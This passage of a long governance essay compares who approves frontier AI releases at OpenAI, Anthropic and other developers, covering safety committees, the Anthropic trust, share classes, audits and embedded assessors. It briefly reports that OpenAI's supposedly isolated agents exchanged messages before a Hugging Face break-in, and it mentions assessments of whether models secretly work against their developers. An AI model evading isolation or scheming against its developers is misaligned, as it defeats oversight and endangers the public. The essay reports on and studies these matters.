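Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". The newer framework does not require OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and applies mostly to models released to customers. It also leaves out SAG's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it is broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion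 in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Executives can change that document more freely than the newer one, even though it contains the stricter promises.

### The other developers

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave release decisions jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the trust before acting. Changes to the policy needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first. This was a stronger check than OpenAI's, because the people bound by the rules could not rewrite them alone. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development. Its public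 statements about who approves releases have also been inconsistent, since in 2024 it described its board as ultimately responsible for signing off on new frontier models. That may help explain why Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus.

Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to internal governance bodies and does not name one person who gives final approval. Meta's refers to senior leaders, and xAI's assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but does not clearly identify who approves a release. At Meta and xAI, the case for control by executives is hard to separate from the case for control by owners, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are both executives and owners.

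Companies revise these policies often, so the table names the edition that each row describes. Anthropic's row shows the chain before the 2026 rewrite.

| Developer and edition | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who may overrule | Who may change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff write reports; SAG recommends | Chief executive or delegate | The board; the SSC can halt a release | Chief executive or delegate, after SAG's review |
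| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff write reports; internal experts comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general powers | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff test the model and argue that it is safe | An internal governance body | Alphabet, through ordinary corporate control | No clearly named person or body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Senior leaders | Zuckerberg, as chief executive and controlling voter | No clearly named person or body |
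| xAI, August 2025 | Staff, with "risk owners" for some dangers | No clearly named person or body | Musk, through control of SpaceX | No clearly named person or body |

### Checks inside the company

Supporters of executive control don't have to trust executives completely, because a company can appoint a safety officer to make sure it follows its own policy. How much this helps depends on the officer's independence. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is also a co-founder, so both people who approved releases under the 2025 policy had large shareholdings.

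In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett describes how AI developers could use a system from banks and other large companies. Under this system, the teams that build a product are responsible for its risks. Separate risk and safety staff advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

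In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that these auditors could find weak controls, inform the board more accurately, and hear from staff afraid to complain to their managers. An auditor would check that the tests in the report took place and that the executives followed their own procedure, but would not decide whether to release the tester's model. At OpenAI, an auditor who asked in June 2026 whether monitoring covered the hacking tests would have learned that it did not. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that will not be enough for the most advanced systems. Auditors also need technical skill, and they can grow too friendly with colleagues they see every day.

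A board without its own source of information relies mainly on what the chief executive tells it. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. But a breakdown in trust is also a safety problem when the board relies on the chief executive for information about safety.

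Staff can be another source of information if they are safe from retaliation. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework and promises to investigate. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer and called for a way to take complaints about him to the board. Such promises are hard to rely on when the company controls an employee's shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

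### Outside evaluators in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access an employee would have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists safety cases, safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents as the areas the plan covered.

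OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

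The assessors have less access than an employee does. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves who is on the assessors' teams, chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. If other employees approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Under these terms, an OpenAI tester with an unwelcome result might never meet the assessors.

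OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. Nobody forced OpenAI to start the programme in this form, and the assessors should learn far more than outsiders normally do, but OpenAI keeps a lot of control over what they see.

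### Executives as judges of their own work

Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the people who propose and carry out a decision should not also approve and monitor it. OpenAI's framework combines these roles in the chief executive, who sets the company's plans, decides how much to spend on safeguards, and then judges whether those safeguards are good enough for the release he planned.

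Executives paid in stock also have a personal reason to approve. This applies to some more than others. Altman, for example, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. But an executive without shares can still want to beat a competitor or avoid admitting that a project has failed. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The court has yet to test those allegations.

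Defenders of executive control reply that published rules and outside evaluators discourage cheating. Not For Private Gain could identify the gap in OpenAI's Critical safeguards because the framework was public. Outsiders can also compare companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies against 65 criteria, some of which cover how each company governs risk. However, outsiders can read a company's promises in its framework but often can't see whether it kept them. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to publish very much.

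OpenAI has conceded part of the objection. In a June 2026 policy paper, it wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. It did not propose handing its own release decisions to anyone else in the meantime.

Exposure also takes time. An executive who expects Apollo to publish a damaging report next spring has a reason to be careful now, particularly if he plans to release more models afterwards. But Apollo cannot stop a release under its agreement, so if he overrules Apollo this week, customers will have the model months before they can read the report.

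## The case for an independent committee with a veto: OpenAI

If a committee could refuse the release, the executive who overruled Apollo would have to wait, even if he disagreed with its reasons. The case for such a veto starts with the problems of letting owners or executives decide. An owner can lose no more than his stake, however much harm a release causes, and executives end up judging their own safeguards. Committee members who owe investors nothing and had no part in planning the release have neither problem.

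The owner in the earlier example released a model a month early because he would gain $1 billion and his own expected loss was only $500 million. A committee member with no duty to him would ignore his profit and count the whole expected harm of $10 billion. She would weigh that harm against the good the model could do for its users in that month, and she would wait unless the benefit was enormous.

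Holding a veto is also a smaller job than running a company. The members decide whether the evidence for one release is good enough, without having to choose research projects or set prices. The executives who want the release have to produce that evidence. Even a committee that seldom objects may make staff more careful, because they know someone outside management will read their work. A mistaken refusal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because the company can release the model a month later but cannot recall published weights or undo a break-in.

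The main objection is that such a committee may be too cautious. Everyone will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, but few people will ever know which patients lost out because the committee held back a model that would have helped their doctors. The committee may also delay a careful company while a careless competitor goes ahead. A duty to weigh a release's public benefit as well as its dangers reduces this problem, and OpenAI's committee members have roughly that duty.

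OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, did much to shape the committee's present legal position. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit run charitable projects and give up control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice credits Jennings and Bonta with prompting the company to keep the nonprofit in charge. Jennings hired outside lawyers and financial advisers to study the revised plan, and one of her aims was to stop investors' interests from diluting the safety mission.

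The campaigners at Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep much more control than it did, but their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the nonprofit's approval rights over safety and security decisions the most important improvement on the original proposal.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Jennings's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same commitments.

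Under Clause 8, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and the same rule applies to every decision SSC members make in that role. The company had to write this into its certificate of incorporation, which should help directors defend themselves if a shareholder sues them over a costly delay.

However, directors who consider only the mission can still weigh benefits other than safety. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who believes that an early release would speed up medical research could vote for it in good conscience. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director could also reason that serving investors helps the mission, because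 OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). But the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, so Attorney General Jennings has grounds to object if directors leave safety out.

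Clause 9 keeps the SSC within the Foundation and requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Without the contract, the committee would have no obvious authority over the company's staff, who work for a different corporation, and the Foundation would have to rely on replacing directors. The clause refers to the development of models as well as their deployment, so the company may also need the committee's approval for some training runs or for internal use. That depends on the contract and a board resolution from September 2024, and OpenAI has published neither.

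It is also unclear whether OpenAI can release a model if the committee does nothing. It can't if a release needs the committee's approval, but it can if the committee only has a power to halt releases. Clause 11 of the memorandum describes a power to halt, while clause 9 refers to approval in line with earlier practice. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for data before its "final review", according to Not For Private Gain. This suggests that in practice at least some models go to the committee before customers get them.

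Under clause 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and not of the company. He may attend meetings of the company's full board and its board committees, and he must receive any extra material on safety that the company's directors get. This ensures that he knows as much as they do, but if the executives have not told the board about the tester's result, he would have to use the committee's separate right under the Preparedness Framework to demand information.

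Clause 11 lets the SSC require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the model falls below the company's own danger thresholds. This is probably the committee's most valuable power, because the executives control the thresholds. If they raised a threshold so that a model passed, the committee could still halt its release.

Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for engineers to repeat the tester's experiments, and the executives could not refuse simply because of the cost.

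Clause 17 requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 but does not seem to have published the first report by early December 2026. The clause sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that a report later in December would still be on time. Not For Private Gain called for the report to explain how the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and what it knew before the Hugging Face break-in, which is more detail than clause 17 requires.

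### If the committee objects

Suppose Altman approves the tester's model, but the SSC decides that the safeguards against hacking need another month. The committee can tell the company to hold the model without having to show that the model crossed a threshold or that Altman broke a rule.

Altman's easiest response is to negotiate. He can offer more test results, better monitoring, or a release to a few vetted customers, and the committee can accept, because it can require smaller safety measures as well as a complete halt. If he releases the model anyway, the company has probably breached its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation could sue, or replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him, but both take longer than putting a model online. In the first few hours, the veto depends on employees refusing to carry out the forbidden release, and they can refuse only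 if they have been told of the committee's decision.

The company's board has no stated power to overrule the committee. Its directors must consider only the mission, so they cannot object on the grounds of lost sales. They could argue that the dispute has nothing to do with safety or security. That would be difficult to argue about a model that helps people break into networks, but easier about one that flatters lonely users to keep them talking for hours, which the company might call a matter of product design.

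Directors who wanted the release would have a better chance through the Foundation. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and a board can normally change the powers and membership of its own committees. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The directors would have to act for the mission when voting, and the Foundation would have to tell Bonta in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. But clause 11 sets no minimum notice period and doesn't clearly cover replacing the committee's members. The memorandum's 21-day notice rule applies to other changes, such as a change of control or moving the headquarters out of California.

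Microsoft, a large outside investor, could do very little directly. Shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but, as Not For Private Gain explains, they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would be needed. Microsoft's 27% would not be enough on its own, but the other shareholders could not reach that threshold without it.

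Shareholders could not lift the veto by removing directors, because they have no power over the SSC's members and only the Foundation can appoint replacement directors. Microsoft could sue the company's directors for ignoring its financial interests, but clause 8 requires them to ignore those interests. Microsoft's best option would probably be commercial pressure, such as buying less from OpenAI.

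The attorneys general have no vote on releases. If the company defied the committee, Bonta could ask the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum, to enforce it. Jennings could act in Delaware for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who her office says are all of humanity.

The committee might instead approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene then too, because the committee's members would have breached their duty to the mission. This seems right in principle, but the breach would be difficult to prove. The members could say that they honestly expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess them. The campaign wants the attorneys general to require the committee to write down its reasons for important decisions when it makes them, which would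 at least show what the members had considered.

### Two boards with nearly the same people

When Kolter became chair in September 2024, the other members of the SSC were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the company's board. If the other three are still on the committee, most of its members also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

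A director on both boards must balance investors' interests against the mission when she discusses next year's revenue, but disregard those interests when the discussion turns to whether a model is safe. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can do this consistently. If they end up loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to replace the company's board means very little, because they would have to use it to replace themselves.

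The memorandum's remedy is to train these directors every year on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training, with help from outside lawyers, so the directors are taught to resist commercial pressure partly by an employee of the business.

Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the restructuring, notes that D'Angelo has a personal stake in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but the memorandum lets the company's own board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

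The Foundation has its own financial interest. It owns shares and has a right to receive more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the SSC favour speed. Clause 8 requires the members to ignore the investors' gains, but a larger endowment would pay for more charity, so they could regard the Foundation's own gains as part of the mission.

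Overlapping boards do have an advantage, because directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans, staff and weaknesses, while a completely separate board might hear only what executives chose to tell it. This argument for overlap would be stronger if the SSC had staff to check what it heard. Clause 13 gives the Foundation a right to such staff, so if there are none, as the public record suggests, the Foundation's directors are partly responsible.

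Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. The testimony may be weak evidence of that, because Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit was never going to do itself. But the Foundation's hiring also supports the campaign's interpretation. The Foundation made its first full-time appointments in March 2026, and those the campaign could find were for grants and general operations.

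The vague scope of the committee's power is another concern. OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue, and Not For Private Gain criticized the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering other decisions, such as lobbying. A vague term could help the committee by covering dangers that nobody foresaw in 2025, but only if the committee has the final say on what the term means. The documents that might show whether it does are private. The attorneys general are better informed than the public, because clause 9 requires OpenAI to give Bonta the contract and any material amendments.

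The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests, before any decision about release. It is not publicly known whether the SSC had heard that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, or whether it had any say in restarting the tests. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, dismissed the nonprofit's control as "illusory" when OpenAI restructured. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is a partial answer to this criticism. OpenAI gave another in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning language models until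 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government.

Christiano would be a surprising choice for a company that wanted a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, though he called these figures subjective and unstable. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

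Christiano does not sit on the company's board, so his appointment also met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. OpenAI had until late October to find one. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, which is fair as far as the number of directors goes. But Christiano has spent years studying how models might deceive their testers, so he can ask better questions than most directors could. He could read a tester's report himself and tell whether the tester had tried hard enough to get the model to misbehave.

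He still has only one vote on the committee, and two Foundation directors out of eleven cannot protect the committee's powers if the others decide to weaken them. He could resign and explain why, which would embarrass OpenAI after it had recruited him for his independence, but he can do this only once. He also can't read every report, and his appointment does not give the committee its own staff. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI could fill part of the gap if their findings reach the SSC directly and early enough to affect a release.

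### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum unless both sides agree, but the agreement sets no fines. Bonta's strongest threat was to oppose the restructuring, and he gave up most of that leverage once it went ahead. His decision was conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information, but it is hard to imagine a court undoing the restructuring now that investors have put tens of billions of dollars more into the company.

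California Attorney General Bonta can also sue, as he did over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the nonprofit that is supposed to restrain the business must defend itself in the same case. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that never signed a memorandum. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

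OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the break-in. The court will have to judge those steps, but long after the decisions that led to the attack.

Attorneys general also depend on the company for information. Clause 18 requires senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and Foundation directors to be available twice a year. It also requires OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations. Bonta still had to issue a subpoena in September 2026, and in November his office complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about its security incidents, the L.A. Times reported. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and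 would continue to do so.

The memorandum lets Bonta hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. If he wanted an expert opinion on whether the tester's model was safe, his office would have to pay for it. Both attorneys general are also elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

### Making a safety committee compulsory

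OpenAI's committee has its present powers because two attorneys general could block a nonprofit's restructuring. Few other developers have a nonprofit parent, so regulators would need a different way to get similar terms. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen proposed that state corporate law require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. They modelled it on the audit, pay and nominating committees that are standard at listed companies.

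Fan and Nguyen propose a committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would take advice from inside and outside the company, recommend safety rules to the board, and require regular audits to check that managers followed them. They accept that this would cost startups money they would rather spend building models, but they think the danger justifies the expense.

The proposed committee would improve on OpenAI's arrangement by requiring expertise, since the California memorandum does not require SSC members to know anything about AI. It would be weaker in other ways. Fan and Nguyen do not mention a veto, so the rest of the board could apparently release the model against the committee's advice. The committee would also belong to the company's own board and serve the shareholders. Fan and Nguyen chose this deliberately because they regard OpenAI's combination of a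 nonprofit and a business as a failure, and they cite the resignations of several safety leaders in May 2024. They wrote before the 2025 restructuring, when OpenAI had not yet agreed to the mission-only rule.

Independent experts may be hard to find, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or depend on one for research funding. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates, an odd choice because the association represents the investors from whom the committee should be independent. The comparison with audit committees is also limited, because auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed and widely accepted standards, while there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough to release.

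A rule for startups would not clearly apply to Google DeepMind or Meta. A state's corporate law governs only companies incorporated there, and a company that dislikes the rules can reincorporate elsewhere. SpaceX has moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas, so a Delaware statute would not give Grok's testers a committee to appeal to.

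## The case for trustees who choose the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left decisions about individual models to the company's directors and executives, and let the outside trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose most of the directors. They could instead have set up a committee with a veto, as OpenAI did.

Anthropic gave its reasons when it announced the trust in 2023. Shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Many directors are also paid partly in shares. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating, but the public has no contract with an AI developer and can't charge it for the risks it creates. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Anthropic thought AI might create larger ones than any earlier technology, before laws had adapted.

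The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public interest when they decide whether to release a model, but nobody who represents the public can dismiss them if they ignore it. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that elects directors but gains nothing when the share price rises. Anthropic still expected the board to make the important decisions.

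The trustees' job is in some ways easier than that of OpenAI's committee. The committee's part-time members have to judge whether the evidence about a particular model is good enough, while the trustees mostly judge people. Over several months, the trustees can find out whether the directors ask hard questions and get honest answers, even if they could not interpret a test result themselves. Executives still make the decisions they know most about, but the directors above them no longer depend on investors for their seats.

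Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme risks and did not expect them to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy. For example, it wanted them to make sure that its leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully and protect them from theft by hostile governments, even if a competitor reached the market first.

The designers also wanted to avoid a crisis like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers the weekend of that crisis that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim, but that she could imagine something similar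 happening there. Defenders of the trust should probably hope that Hadfield is right, because a chief executive would have little reason to listen to trustees who could never bring about his dismissal.

Investors have accepted the arrangement so far. In November 2026, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), above the range of $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). So a developer can raise a lot of money while trustees choose most of its board, though perhaps only because the buyers did not expect the trustees to cost them much.

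### How the trust works

The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, according to three lawyers who drafted the arrangement (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set it up, and they can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, and the LTBT's aim is the same as Anthropic's.

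Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Serving trustees elect new ones, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views, but the company has no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it easy for the others to drop a colleague who neglects the job, but also one who makes trouble.

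The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights, so a trustee loses no money by forcing a delay and gains none by preventing a disaster. The design therefore relies on her conscience and her concern for her reputation to make her act.

Anthropic must give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account lists these actions. They presumably include a merger, but might not include the release of a dangerous model. Morley and colleagues describe them as actions by the board, so the duty to give notice might not apply if the chief executive alone approved a release.

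The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the likely benefit. The trustees could probably obtain the tester's report on these terms if they knew it existed.

### Five classes of shares

In 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and its share of the board was due to grow in stages. By the time the company filed its prospectus in October 2026, the trust had a majority of the board's seven seats. Vonk, writing a week after trading began on 19 November, describes the same division of power in the listed company. The table is based on his account and Anthropic's filing.

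| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google; Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
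| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the vote, so the founders' power doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. Their power also doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. By contrast, Musk has to keep a certain number of shares to control SpaceX.

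Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get votes, but these would dilute other Class A holders' votes and leave the founders at 50.1%. Anthropic's public benefit fund holds 6.5% of all the stock, also as Class N shares, so it could not vote against the founders either.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes may therefore be very important in a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees, even though Class E covers few matters.

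### How four founders fill three seats

The trust's share carries no vote on the three remaining directors. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of that vote, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express explains. Any four of the seven founders can therefore direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos points out.

Suppose four founders want a certain candidate, while the other three and every public shareholder want someone else. The opponents can cast at most 49.9% of the votes, all from Class A shares, so the four founders' candidate wins. The same four can fill all three seats this way. If all seven agree, the ordinary shares they own, roughly a tenth of the company, would bring their total to about 55% or slightly more, depending on how many of the company's other shares have votes.

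The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice and must have faith in seven people. This is true of the general vote. Their lack of a voice may even help safety, since shareholders who want faster growth can't use these three seats to get it. The founders can fill them with people who share their views on safety, but they can also choose people who will support Dario Amodei against the trust.

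Control by seven founders is less risky than control by one person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX, where Musk needs nobody's agreement. But Anthropic's founders are hardly independent judges. They left OpenAI together, two are siblings, and Jared Kaplan has been the officer responsible for the company's safety policy.

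The group will also get smaller. The founders' extra votes end only when fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC, according to Vonk. If three remained and still decided by majority, two people could direct 50.1% of Anthropic's votes. Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will decide general votes, but Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL. New shareholders would need several years to replace all the directors they elect.

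### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which would be a natural place to send the tester's report. According to KSL, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Neither is an AI specialist, though drug companies like Narasimhan's regularly have to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026.

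KSL does not describe the committee's duties, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has to show the committee a model before release, and whether its members can do more than advise. Delaware law would allow the board to give the committee the power to refuse a release, because a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee without asking shareholders. But a majority of the directors could normally take that power back just as easily. OpenAI's committee is better protected because its powers also rest on a contract and an agreement with California's attorney general.

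### If the trustees object

If Amodei approves the tester's model and the trustees think he is wrong, they cannot forbid the release. They also cannot dismiss him or any other employee, and an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that they would still lack that power after the trust had chosen most of the board.

The trustees would probably start by calling the directors they had elected. A majority of the board can order Amodei to wait, or dismiss him if he refuses. If the directors can meet quickly, they might act before customers get the model. They would also have to consider the cost of a delay.

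Anthropic has made such a delay easier to defend to shareholders who bought at $83, because it disclosed the possibility in advance. It warned investors that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to postpone or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders also said the company might move more slowly for safety, even if competitors benefit.

If the directors side with Amodei, the trustees can start replacing them. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust might be able to remove them by signing a document, as a parent company can, although that depends on Anthropic's charter. Finding new directors would take longer, because each candidate would have to agree to join the board in the middle of a dispute with Anthropic's founders. The new directors would then have to study the evidence before voting, because simply following the trustees'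 wishes would breach their own duty. Even if this took only a week, customers could have the model by then.

If the three directors elected by the founders support Amodei, the trustees would also need all four of the others to vote against him, because a board decision takes four of the seven votes.

The trustees may not fully control that fourth vote. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust directly elects three directors and nominates a seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Head Topics expects the founders to control. If they do, neither side could fill the seat alone, but the founders could block the removal of a sitting director who agreed with them. The trustees might then replace their other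 three directors and still lose by four votes to three.

An AI-assisted rewrite is weak evidence, and both Vonk and Stokel-Walker attribute four seats to the trust without mentioning any such condition. But on the cover of its filing, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which allows for an exception. Any exception would matter because the argument for the trust depends on its power to replace a majority of the board.

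Even if the trustees won the vote, they might not be able to enforce the result. Employees could threaten to leave with Amodei, as OpenAI's employees did with Altman, and the founders would still choose three directors.

### Who can sue

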